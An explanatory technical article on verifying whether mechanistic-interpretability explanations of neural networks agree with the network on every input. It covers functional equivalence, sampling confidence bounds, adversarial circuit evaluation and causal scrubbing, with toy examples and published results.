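# Checking that an extracted explanation matches a neural network on every input

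## The claim being checked, and what "all inputs" means

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their answers. Developers choose a network's structure and how it learns, but the procedure it follows comes from training, in the form of a large collection of numbers. Researchers who study those numbers sometimes produce a much shorter description, such as a program, a formula or a small part of the network, and claim that this is how the network does a particular task. The short description is called an *extracted explanation*. Researchers mostly defend such explanations with examples and experiments, which cover only the inputs they tried. Checking whether the explanation and the network agree on *every* input requires first specifying which inputs and outputs to compare and how closely the two must agree.

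### A network small enough to write out

Language models have billions of weights, but a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, already has all the parts that matter here:

```
a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 20)
output = x₂ + 1.01·a + 0.5·b
```

The numbers in these lines, such as 1.01 and 0.5, are the *weights*. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The *activations*, a and b, are intermediate values that the network computes from each input. On the input (7, 3), the activations are a = 4 and b = 0, and the output is 7.04. On (3, 7), both activations are 0 and the output is 7. Someone who looked at a few dozen such cases might propose that the network returns the larger of its two inputs, an extracted explanation that is nearly right.

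An *ablation* replaces a component's activations with zero, an average, or values from another input to see whether the component matters. Setting b to zero changes nothing on (7, 3), where b is already zero, but on (15, 15) it changes the output from 20 to 15. A researcher who tried only small numbers would conclude that b has no effect and would keep the rest, x₂ and a, as the *circuit*. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse part of the network's graph of computations that is enough to reproduce a given behavior.

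A circuit computes a function only once the components outside it have values, so whoever proposes the circuit must also choose the ablation that sets them. Setting those components to zero gives a different function from setting them to their averages. For this reason, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) includes the ablation values in its definition.

Explanations of real networks are longer than "return the larger input" but are the same kind of description. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to decide whether a logical formula has a solution. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₃", and at most five true-or-false variables. In their explanation, the early part of the network turns the formula's text into a list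 of clauses, and the later part tries assignments of true and false to see whether one satisfies every clause.

### Every input, or nearly every input

Write N for the network, E for the explanation and D for the *domain*, the set of inputs that the claim covers. *Functional equivalence* is then the statement

> for every x in D, N(x) = E(x).

One disagreement anywhere in D makes it false, however many agreements surround it.

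Palumbo and colleagues call agreement on every input the ideal, but "much too strong in practice", and ask for something weaker:

> for x drawn at random from a stated distribution, N(x) = E(x) with probability at least 1 − ε.

Here ε is the share of disagreements the researcher will tolerate, and a random sample can bound the actual share. A small ε still leaves the second statement much weaker than the first. The network for 2-SAT, a problem about formulas, shows the difference. Even if every clause must use two different variables, there are at least 80¹⁰ ways to write ten clauses, or about 10¹⁹. If all of these are equally likely, an explanation that matches the network with probability 0.999 can still be wrong on about 10¹⁶ formulas.

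The weaker statement also depends on the input distribution, unlike the stronger one. Inputs that are rare in the sample may be common in use, or an adversary may look for them. On a continuous domain, even ε = 0 does not guarantee agreement on every input, because the network and the explanation can disagree at a single point that has probability zero. The probabilistic claim may well be the one that matters for predicting a network's behavior on ordinary inputs, but it cannot rule out rare exceptions, and people usually want a proof in order to rule them out.

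### What has to be settled before the claim means anything

**The domain.** The simplest domain is a list. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) fixes a list of 1,280 prompts and limits its main result to them. A domain can also be a finite set described by a rule, such as the 121 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 10, or all the 2-SAT formulas above, which are too numerous to run one by one. Even short inputs can make a finite domain very large. With a vocabulary of 32 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), there are about 10¹⁵ strings of length ten.

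For images and measurements, the natural domain is often a continuous region. Hadad and colleagues consider every picture within a small distance of a given picture. This set is infinite, so testing its members one by one can never finish. When they tested sampled inputs to select circuits in a network that reads handwritten digits, only about 19 percent of the circuits held up across the surrounding region. Other claims cover inputs of any length, such as an explanation of how a network matches brackets in strings of any length. Checking every string up to length ten doesn't establish that such an explanation holds for strings of length eleven.

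**Outputs covered by the claim.** A language model gives a score to each token in its vocabulary, and a claim may cover all the scores, the top-scoring token, or less. Somani uses *projected decisions*, which record only which of a few named candidate tokens has the highest score. An explanation that matches all the network's scores also matches every projected decision. Matching only the top token in the whole vocabulary doesn't guarantee this, because that token may not be a candidate, and the highest-scoring candidate may then differ.

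**The tolerance.** Networks compute with real-valued weights that training has only roughly adjusted, and a tidy formula will seldom match them to the last digit. Hadad and colleagues therefore require that the distance between the circuit's output and the network's output stay at or below a number δ for every input in the region:

> for every x in D, ‖N(x) − E(x)‖ ≤ δ.

Even when δ is small, the explanation and the network may make different decisions. If each score can be off by δ, the gap between two scores can be off by 2δ, so two candidates whose scores differ by less than 2δ may swap order.

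The two-input network shows how much these choices matter. The explanation is "the larger input" in every row below, and the weights never change.

| Domain | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers 0 to 10 | Identical outputs | False: (7, 3) gives 7.04, not 7 |
| Whole numbers 0 to 10 | Same output after rounding to a whole number | True for all 121 pairs |
| All real numbers from 0 to 10 | Same output after rounding | False: (5.48, 0) gives 6, not 5 |
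| All real numbers from 0 to 10 | Outputs within 0.1 | True |
| All real numbers from 0 to 20 | Outputs within 0.1 | False: (15, 15) gives 20, not 15 |
| All real numbers | Outputs within any fixed tolerance | False: the error grows without limit |

So "the explanation matches the network" is true or false here depending on words that a summary would probably leave out.

Functional equivalence compares the outputs for each input, not the steps that produce them, so two quite different mechanisms can pass. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example with two binary inputs and six components, whose outputs the network combines by XOR (the operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1). Most of the components cancel, and the network returns x₂. One component computes x₂ directly, and a circuit made of that component alone agrees with the network on all four inputs. A circuit of two other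 components, one giving x₁ and the other x₁ XOR x₂, also agrees on all four, so both circuits are functionally equivalent to the network even though they share no components.

A researcher who wants to say *how* the network gets its answer therefore needs to check more than whether the outputs match. Palumbo and colleagues divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps and provide translations between the network's activations and the explanation's symbols. In the 2-SAT case, one can then check whether the activations after the early part translate into the list of clauses that the explanation predicts, and whether the network still gives the same answer when its activations are replaced with the explanation's list, translated back into activations. They check each step alone and also all the steps up to that point together, because errors add up. If each of twenty steps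 may be wrong on 5 percent of inputs, the error rates for individual steps alone can't rule out that the whole chain is wrong on every input. Researchers can also check the steps with tests such as causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs.

It also matters which two objects are being compared. Somani separates the claim that a circuit agrees with the full network from the claim that the circuit agrees with a symbolic program. If both claims hold on the same domain and for the same outputs, the program agrees with the network there too. If a researcher has shown only the second claim, the circuit may do the task correctly without being what the original network uses.

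### How a claim gets easier and says less

Somani's main example is a circuit for closing quotations. The model is about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and Somani modified the model before the check. The circuit has three connections, with zeros in place of everything outside it. Somani proved the claim that, on all 1,280 prompts, the circuit makes the same projected decision as a short reference program, meaning the same choice when the only candidates are the single and the double quotation mark.

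Half of the prompts require a single quotation mark and half require a double one, so an explanation has to include how the opening mark determines the answer. If the domain were restricted to the 640 prompts that require a double mark, the proof would need half as many cases and the reference program would still pass. But the explanation "always answer with a double quotation mark" would also pass, even though it doesn't describe a mechanism.

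The choice of outputs has a similar effect. With two candidates, a checker only has to determine which of two scores is larger and can ignore the scores of roughly fifty thousand other tokens. The result could therefore hold even if a comma or the word "the" had the top score on every prompt. Somani makes no claim about the full vocabulary. With a single candidate, the check would be even easier, but every explanation would pass because there would be only one possible answer.

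A proof about 1,280 prompts and two tokens is still a proof, unlike a vague claim about "quotation handling". Such a narrow claim becomes a problem only when someone reports the proof without stating its domain.

### Certificate, counterexample, or neither

A checker usually tests functional equivalence by searching for an input in D on which the network and the explanation disagree. The search can end in three ways.

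If the checker shows that no such input exists, the result is a *certificate*. For the two-input network on real numbers from 0 to 10, a two-line certificate covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. The sum of the inputs never exceeds 20, so b is always zero, and the output differs from the larger input by exactly 0.01·a. Since a is at most 10, the difference is at most 0.1.

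An input on which the explanation and the network disagree is a *counterexample*. In another of Somani's experiments, a proposed program for quotation marks agreed with every example in the data used to fit it. A solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas) then found a three-symbol counterexample, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. On this input, the circuit chose a single quotation mark and the program chose a double one.

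The remaining possibility is an *inconclusive result*, where the checker runs out of time or its proof method is too weak to settle the question. Somani got this result when checking a related property, whether small changes to the last internal activations could change a decision. The network contained a normalization layer, which rescales activations by a formula with several branches, and for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task the permitted changes crossed from one branch into another. The verifier reported "unknown", meaning it had neither found a changed decision nor ruled one out. A version retrained without normalization passed at the same settings. This suggests that the inconclusive result was due more to the method and the layer than to the decisions themselves, although the retrained version is a different network.

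A counterexample requires less trust than a certificate, because anyone can confirm it by running the network and the explanation on that one input. A certificate can be trusted only if the checker is *sound*, meaning that it never reports a proof of a false claim, and the translation of the network into the checker's language is correct.

After finding a counterexample, one can either repair the explanation or shrink the domain to exclude that input. Shrinking the domain is legitimate if the new domain is stated with the claim. Somani kept such a counterexample for the three-connection circuit, a short synthetic input outside the 1,280 prompts, as a record of where the claim stops holding. A test that finds no disagreement on sampled inputs does not settle whether the claim holds for every input, unless the sample covers the whole domain.

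### Where things stand in December 2026

Checks over a full domain exist for small networks and for specially prepared ones. Tan and colleagues note that proof and verification methods currently work on small models, and they know of no established way to get provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from complete explanations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how the team at the AI company Anthropic, whose main long-term aim was "fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks, now gives more weight to work that could help safety at once or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Both decisions are judgments about which work is most useful and do not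 show that complete explanations are impossible. Cammarata is much more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), arguing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Even if that is right, understanding most neurons would not prove that an explanation and a network agree on every input.

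## Testing on sampled inputs

The least compute-intensive way to compare an explanation with a network is to run both on a sample of inputs and count how often they disagree. A properly drawn sample can't rule out rare disagreements, but it puts a numerical limit on how common disagreements are.

Before testing, the researcher fixes the explanation, what counts as agreement, the input distribution, and the number of tests, n. A program then draws n inputs independently from that distribution. The researcher runs the network and the explanation on each input and reports the number of disagreements, k, together with n and a confidence bound. Sampling requires only n runs of the network, however large the domain, and doesn't require translating the network into logic, so it works on networks far too large for current proof methods.

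### The bound after a clean run

Let p be the true disagreement rate, meaning the probability that the network and the explanation disagree on an input drawn from the distribution. One test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a completely clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

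> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n once n is above about 30. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99 percent confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the bound becomes roughly 4.6/n. Medical researchers have the same problem when a small trial records no adverse events. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends the full formula over the shortcut because the formula allows any confidence level.

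The 95 percent confidence level describes the testing procedure. If the true mismatch rate were above the bound, a test would find so few mismatches less than 5 percent of the time. This is not the probability that this particular explanation's mismatch rate is within the bound, which also depends on how plausible the explanation was before the test.

A network that reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 64 has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. If the explanation matches the network on 512 inputs drawn uniformly at random, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/512), or about 0.58 percent. That bound allows about 98,000 disagreements across all inputs.

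| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate | Disagreements still possible within the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 495,000 |
| 512 | 0.58% | about 98,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | about 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | about 50 |

The last column is valid only because every input was equally likely. If the test inputs had come from ordinary text, a set of inputs with a total probability of 0.58 percent could contain most of the domain, because most four-token strings almost never occur there.

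If exactly one input is bad, a sample of n different inputs contains it with probability n/16,777,216. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it, the researcher has to test 95 percent of the domain, or 15,938,356 inputs. Independent draws, which can repeat, require about 50 million tests, three times the size of the domain. Running every input once would take fewer tests and leave no doubt. Even with ten bad inputs, a sample without repeats must cover about 26 percent of the domain for the same chance of catching at least one. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime reports. If 99 percent of a population reports no burglaries, burglary is at least rare, but there may still have been one.

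### When some tests fail

Even after a disagreement has refuted functional equivalence, the researcher may want to know how often the explanation is wrong, and the usual answer is the Clopper–Pearson interval. For k disagreements in n tests, the ends of the 95 percent interval are the solutions for p of two equations:

The upper end of the interval is the disagreement rate at which the probability of k or fewer disagreements in n tests is 0.025. The lower end is the rate at which the probability of k or more disagreements in n tests is 0.025.

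The probability of exactly i disagreements in n tests is C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tests fail. Adding these terms gives the two probabilities, and a computer finds the values of p. The observed number of disagreements would be surprisingly low if the true rate were above the interval, and surprisingly high if it were below. If k is zero, the lower end of the interval is zero.

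Someone who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5 percent on that side. When k = 0, the sum then reduces to the single term (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the formula for a run with no disagreements. With 9 disagreements in 256 tests, the two-sided interval is 1.6 to 6.6 percent, and the upper limit alone is 6.1 percent. One disagreement in 512 tests gives an upper limit of 0.92 percent, compared with 0.58 percent for none. The estimated rate barely changes, but the one disagreement disproves the claim that the explanation matches the network on every input, which a run with no disagreements would have left open.

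### Three rounds of fresh prompts

Both counts, 9 in 256 and 1 in 512, occurred in practice. Before Somani constructed the three-connection quotation circuit, there were several attempts to find an exact circuit already in the GPT-2-scale model. A second task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, used the same kind of ablation and projected decision as the quotation task.

The 128 prompts in one pilot turned out to be 16 different templates, each repeated eight times. If 128 independent prompts show no disagreement, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is 2.3 percent. With 16 prompts the bound is 17 percent, and repeating them does not lower it.

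Somani then ran three protocols, A, B and C, under a stricter rule. Each selected a circuit using development prompts and tested it once on new prompts. These were then "burned", meaning that they joined the development prompts for the next protocol and could never be used for testing again. The programs that generated the prompts did not use the model's outputs.

| Protocol | Prompts for selecting the circuit | New prompts for the test | Quote circuit | Bracket circuit |
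|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256/256 | 247/256 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256/256 | 255/256 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511/512 | 512/512 |

The bracket circuit in protocol A was right on every development prompt but missed nine new ones. Its successor, selected with twice as many development prompts, missed one. For protocol C, Somani registered a new selection rule in advance, which ranked circuits by their largest minimum decision margin instead of by smallest size. The bracket circuit then passed, but it had grown to 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, so it hardly singled anything out. In the same protocol, the quote circuit, with 17 connections, missed one prompt that needed a double quotation mark.

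Somani stopped there instead of selecting yet another circuit to fit the missed prompt. The later proof used a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, made up of the 768 development prompts and the 512 test prompts, so it comes with no test on unseen prompts. Both tasks need the same procedure (find the opening mark, then copy its type), so Somani attributes the difference in circuit size to how the model spreads the two behaviors over its components, not to task difficulty.

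The confidence bounds don't strictly apply to these scores, because deterministic programs generated the prompts instead of sampling them at random from a larger population. The bounds still give a sense of scale. A circuit that is wrong on one random prompt in 500 will pass a test of 256 prompts about 60 percent of the time, so it isn't very surprising that quote circuits passed two tests and failed a larger one. Each protocol also selected its circuit anew, which is another reason the results could differ.

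### What breaks the bound

The derivation assumes that the disagreement rate was fixed before anyone drew the inputs. If a researcher chose the explanation because it fits those inputs, a clean result on them was guaranteed and the formula no longer applies. The bracket circuit is an example, since it had a perfect development score but made nine new errors.

Choosing one circuit from many candidates also invalidates the error bound, though less obviously. Suppose a search program proposes 100 circuits, each wrong on 2 percent of inputs, and their errors are independent. Each circuit has a 0.6 percent chance of passing 256 tests, but the chance that at least one passes is about 43 percent. The ordinary bound for a circuit that passes would be 1.2 percent, below its true error rate. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 percent chance of a wrong bound among the 100 candidates.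 Each gets 0.05 percent, which raises the bound to 2.9 percent, above the true rate.

A bound for a fixed number of tests, n, does not allow for researchers checking their results along the way and deciding each time whether to continue. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the example of checking after 100, 500 and 1,000 tests, where each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. Researchers can instead use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once. A simple version gives the interval after n tests an error allowance of 6 · 0.05/(π²n²). These allowances add up to 5 percent over all n, so researchers can stop whenever they like.

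The simple version gives wider intervals than necessary because their width doesn't depend on how much the results vary. Asiaee gets much narrower intervals from a method based on betting. For each possible value of the average, an imaginary gambler bets against that value, and the method rules the value out once the gambler has multiplied the starting money by 20. If the value were correct, the gambler would have at most a 5 percent chance of ever winning that much. When Asiaee compared a network with an unaltered copy of itself, this method needed 125 tests to establish at least 95 percent agreement, while the simple version needed 4,172. Fixing the number of tests in advance reduces it to 59, so being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of tests needed.

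Some researchers also steer the sampling, testing more inputs like the ones that have already failed. The plain average then describes the steered sample, not the original distribution. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by the test's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the steered one, and by mixing in enough ordinary draws to keep the weights from becoming huge. The correction works, but steering may not reduce the number of tests needed. In one comparison, steered sampling took a median of 3,800 tests to establish 90 percent agreement, while ordinary sampling took 1,217.

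None of these corrections helps if the distribution changes after the test. Tests on inputs from 0 to 10, however many, would have missed the earlier two-input network's failure at (15, 15), and Hadad and colleagues saw circuits that had done well on sampled images fail after small changes to an image. In an example from Asiaee, the tests swap internal values for those from another image. A pruned digit-reading network agreed with the original in 99 percent of tests when each value had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, and in 69 percent when the chance was 50 percent. Both figures are correct for their own distributions. Asiaee calls such results "certified", but they certify only an average over a stated distribution, not agreement on every input.

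### Early tests of published circuits

Before these corrections, the main attempt to bring formal statistics to circuits came from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They tested six circuits. Two were synthetic, from transformers that a compiler had built out of known programs. The other four came from trained models:

- the induction circuit, which repeats whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current text;
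- the indirect-object circuit, which completes a sentence about Mary and John, in which John gives something away, with "Mary";
- the greater-than circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year;
- the docstring circuit, which names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

In their equivalence test, Shi and colleagues scored the circuit and the full model on each input, for example by the margin by which the output favored the right name over the wrong one, and counted how often the circuit scored higher. A circuit passed if the data were compatible with it scoring higher on a true share of between 40 and 60 percent of inputs. Despite its name, this does not test functional equivalence. None of the four circuits from trained models passed. The induction circuit outscored its model on 3 percent of inputs, the greater-than circuit on 7 percent, the docstring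 circuit on 10 percent and the indirect-object circuit on 24 percent.

A circuit could pass this test while giving different outputs from its model on every input, as long as it scored better than the model half the time and worse the other half. Applied literally, the test would also fail a circuit that matched its model exactly, because the circuit would never outscore the model. The synthetic circuits do tie with their models everywhere, but Shi and colleagues counted them as passing because they match by design, and noted that the test can't handle ties. Equivalence is also the test's default assumption, so a circuit can pass merely because too few inputs were tested to show a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that would happen.

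Their other tests better show whether a circuit is the right part of the model. To test independence, they removed the circuit and checked whether the remaining network's scores were still statistically related to the full model's. Of the four circuits, only the induction circuit passed. To test minimality, they removed each connection in turn and compared the effect with that of removing one from a randomly added, presumably useless path. The induction circuit passed this test too. The main results list the docstring circuit as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections could be distinguished from the useless ones. About half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, could be removed with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

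The indirect-object and greater-than circuits still approximated GPT-2 better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections did. This is decent evidence that the proposed circuits capture something real, but it doesn't rule out many wrong outputs.

Later work has made the statistics more careful, but it still doesn't check every input. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to the data or settings can make a discovery method return a very different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method guaranteed to return the same circuit after a limited number of edits to the dataset, but a stable method can still consistently return a circuit that disagrees with the network. According to the survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), there is still no consensus on how to judge whether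 an interpretation is complete or will generalize, and corrections for testing thousands of neurons at once are among the remaining work.

Asiaee returned to the indirect-object task with the newer intervals, measuring how much of GPT-2's normal preference for the right name comes back when a damaged run receives the circuit's activations from an intact one. A circuit of 13 attention heads recovered 97.2 percent on average, and 102 tests were enough to establish a figure of at least 90 percent. A circuit of only three recovered 96.4 percent and needed 110 tests. The two averages are nearly the same, which is a reason to look at individual inputs.

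### Looking for the worst input

The tail of the distribution is the place to look, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* for three of the same circuits. They measured disagreement by the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's next-token probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when the circuit gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the model. They gave the components outside the circuit activations from a second, altered prompt, so each test used a pair of prompts. The figures below are for a million random pairs, matched by the method the circuits' discoverers used.

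| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

If the model is certain of one token, a divergence of 0.59 (using natural logarithms) means that the circuit gives that token a probability of 55 percent, and 8.83 means about one in 7,000. The prompts on which the circuit does badly look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. GPT-2 continues with "Stephen", but the circuit confidently continues with "Jacob". The circuit did especially badly on prompts about kisses and necklaces, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The prompts mentioned only eight different objects, so worse prompts may well exist.

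They also ran a harsher version, in which the altered prompt could mention a different place and object. The mean divergence for the indirect-object circuit rose from 0.59 to 5.15, and the worst case rose to 14.64, even though neither the place nor the object should matter according to the published explanation of that circuit.

The greater-than circuit did best in testing, though how well it did depends on the claim being tested. For a range of years starting in 1520, the model's first choice to complete the second year was 30 and the circuit's was 21. Both are acceptable answers to the task, but they are a counterexample to the claim that the circuit and the model always have the same top token.

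The largest divergence in a random sample gives an upper bound on a percentile of the divergences. The chance that 59 independent draws all fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5 percent, so the largest of 59 divergences is an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95 percent confidence. The arithmetic is the same as for a clean run. By a general formula from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 31,236 draws are enough to bound the 99.9th percentile with 99.9 percent confidence. No number of draws bounds the maximum in this way. The draws must be independent here too. The harsher version combined each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 altered prompts, which makes a million pairs, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso count only 1,000 independent samples when they calculate the confidence.

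A program can also search for inputs worse than the worst in a sample. It can start from an input with a large divergence, try replacing one token at a time, keep any replacement that increases the divergence, and repeat. Any counterexample it finds disproves the claim. If it finds none, the claim is no closer to being proved, because the search may have stopped at an input that no single replacement makes worse, while a much worse input differs from it in three tokens. A failed search also gives no confidence bound, because the program did not draw its inputs from the distribution. It therefore makes sense to search first, while the explanation can still be repaired, and to draw the random sample only once the explanation is final.

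## Testing the internal steps with causal scrubbing and related interventions

Tests on random samples and searches for bad inputs compare only final outputs, so an explanation can do well on both and still describe the wrong mechanism. To test the mechanism, researchers change activations inside the network and check whether its output responds as the explanation predicts.

### Sixteen circuits with the same outputs

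The XOR network from Hadad and colleagues, with its two input bits and six components, is small enough to count every possible circuit.

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0 |

Everything except v₁ cancels, so the network returns x₂. A circuit keeps each of the six components or sets it to zero, so there are 2⁶ = 64 candidates. Sixteen of them return x₂ on all four inputs, so they are functionally equivalent to the network.

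Preferring small circuits shortens the list by an amount that depends on how "small" is defined. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} meets this standard, even though removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works on its own. A stricter standard requires that removing any set of components breaks the circuit. Five circuits meet it: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. The smallest is v₁. But the network runs all six components on every input, and its outputs give no evidence that the smallest circuit is the true account.

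The unstable circuits found by Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuit discovery in real networks has a similar problem. *ScrubID identifiability aware auditing for mechanistic interpretability* proposes publishing three measurements alongside a circuit: how much the nearly-best circuits disagree in the worst case, how much the result varies between repeated searches, and how often a component is necessary in one good circuit but not in another. These would help a reader see that there are competing circuits, but not determine which is right.

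### How causal scrubbing works

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, introduced the most general of the early tests for internal steps. If an explanation is right, many of the network's activations can be swapped for activations from other inputs without hurting its performance. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, all at once, and measures how much performance drops.

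The researcher first has to write the explanation down in three parts:

- a graph of the network's computation, in which nodes are calculations and arrows show which results feed into which. The researcher may rearrange it, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, if the outputs stay the same on the whole dataset;
- a graph of the explanation, in which nodes compute simple features of the input, such as "is the first number above 3?";
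- a map from each explanation node to a network node. Every arrow in the explanation must also exist between the matching nodes of the network.

Network nodes outside the map are unimportant according to the explanation. The test then works backward from the output:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset. Its correct answer is the one used to score the run.
2. For each important node that feeds the current node, draw a random input on which the matching explanation node has the same value as before. Use this new input for everything further back along that path.
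3. For all the unimportant nodes that feed the current node, draw one random input, with no restrictions, and take their activations from it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every path reaches the network's input. Then compute forward from the mixture and score the output.
5. Do this for many reference inputs, and compare the average score with the network's normal average.

Redwood Research prefers to replace a node's activation with one from another input, rather than with zero or an average, because the node may never produce those values. An activation from a random input stays within the node's usual range and breaks only the node's connection to the current input.

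### One run by hand

In Redwood Research's example, the input is three numbers. Node A checks whether the first is above 3, node B checks whether the second is above 3, and node D outputs true if either check succeeds. The third number and another node, C, are unimportant.

To make this concrete, let the numbers be random digits from 0 to 9, let the explanation's answer always be the correct one, and suppose that training left a small flaw in the network: A responds only to digits above 4. On the input (4, 0, 0) the explanation therefore gives yes and the network gives no. One scrubbed run might go like this:

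| Node | What the replacement must have in common with the input before it | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | (5, 6, 7), correct answer yes |
| D | The answer is yes | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | The first digit is above 3 | (4, 9, 2) |
| B | The second digit is 3 or less | (6, 1, 5) |
| C | Nothing | (0, 3, 9) |

A keeps the first digit of its input, 4, and gets its other two digits from another random input, because they shouldn't affect it. B likewise keeps only its second digit, 1. Neither A nor B responds, so D outputs no. The correct answer for the reference input was yes, so the run counts as an error.

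The average error rate is the same with and without scrubbing, so it does not reveal the flaw that the test seemed to catch. Without scrubbing, the network is wrong when the first digit is 4 and the second is 3 or less, which happens on 10% × 40% = 4% of inputs. With scrubbing, the correct answer is yes in 84% of runs. In 24/84 of those runs, the input drawn for D has a high first digit and a low second digit, and in one sixth of these A then receives a 4. The error rate is therefore 0.84 × 24/84 × 1/6 = 4%.

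The scrubbed network makes as many errors as the normal one, but on different inputs, so the explanation gets a perfect score even though it disagrees with the network on one input in 25. A researcher could detect the mismatch by comparing each scrubbed output with the network's own output on the same reference input, because the two differ in about 7.6 percent of runs.

All sixteen XOR circuits pass as well. When any one of them is the explanation, causal scrubbing treats the other components as unimportant and takes all their activations from the same random input. On any single input these components XOR to zero, so the output is still x₂. If each unimportant component had its own random input, they would no longer cancel, and the explanation "only v₁ matters" would be wrong half the time. Only the two circuits that contain all of v₁ to v₅ would still pass. Redwood Research chose a shared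 input because separate inputs would make the score depend on whether the researcher had represented a layer as one node or several. That is a sensible reason, but here the choice determines whether fourteen of the sixteen explanations pass.

### Parentheses and repeated names

Redwood Research tried the method on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and if, reading from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. The researchers already suspected that two attention heads, 1.0 and 2.0, checked the count and that a third, 2.1, checked the nesting. (The digits give the layer and the head, both counted from zero.)

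| Explanation | Share of performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check the count, head 2.1 the nesting | 88% |
| The same, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 93% |
| The 93% version, plus where 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 88% |
| The 93% version, plus how 2.1 checks each position | 84% |
| The 93% version with both additions | 72% |

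A more detailed explanation requires more swaps, which give small mistakes in the explanation more chances to worsen the result. In the last row, a single run can combine activations from 51 different inputs. A researcher who had stopped at 88 percent, before the improvement to 93 percent, would have had little reason to think that the feature was wrong, because most strings with equal counts that pass the other check also start correctly.

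These percentages are based on loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct answer less probability. On this scale, 0 percent is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs (4.30) and 100 percent is the network's normal loss (0.0003), so 72 percent corresponds to a loss of 1.22. About 26 percent of the strings are balanced, and a program that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 percent would have a loss of only 0.57. The scrubbed network does worse because it remains very confident when it is wrong. It still gets 82 percent of the answers right, against 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced", so the explanation has captured something, but not 72 percent of the mechanism in any useful sense.

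The other experiment concerned *induction heads*, the attention heads that do the copying in an induction circuit. If "Dursley" has appeared in a text as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", an induction head helps the network predict "ley" after a second "urs". In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it, so the position of "ley" carries a mark for "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head attends to the position with that mark and copies the token there.

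*Causal scrubbing* can test the three inputs of such a head separately. The *query* determines what the current position looks for, the *keys* determine which earlier positions match, and the *values* are what the head copies. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports these shares for a two-layer network:

| Explanation | Query | Keys | Values | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
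| The standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, but where they look doesn't depend on the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
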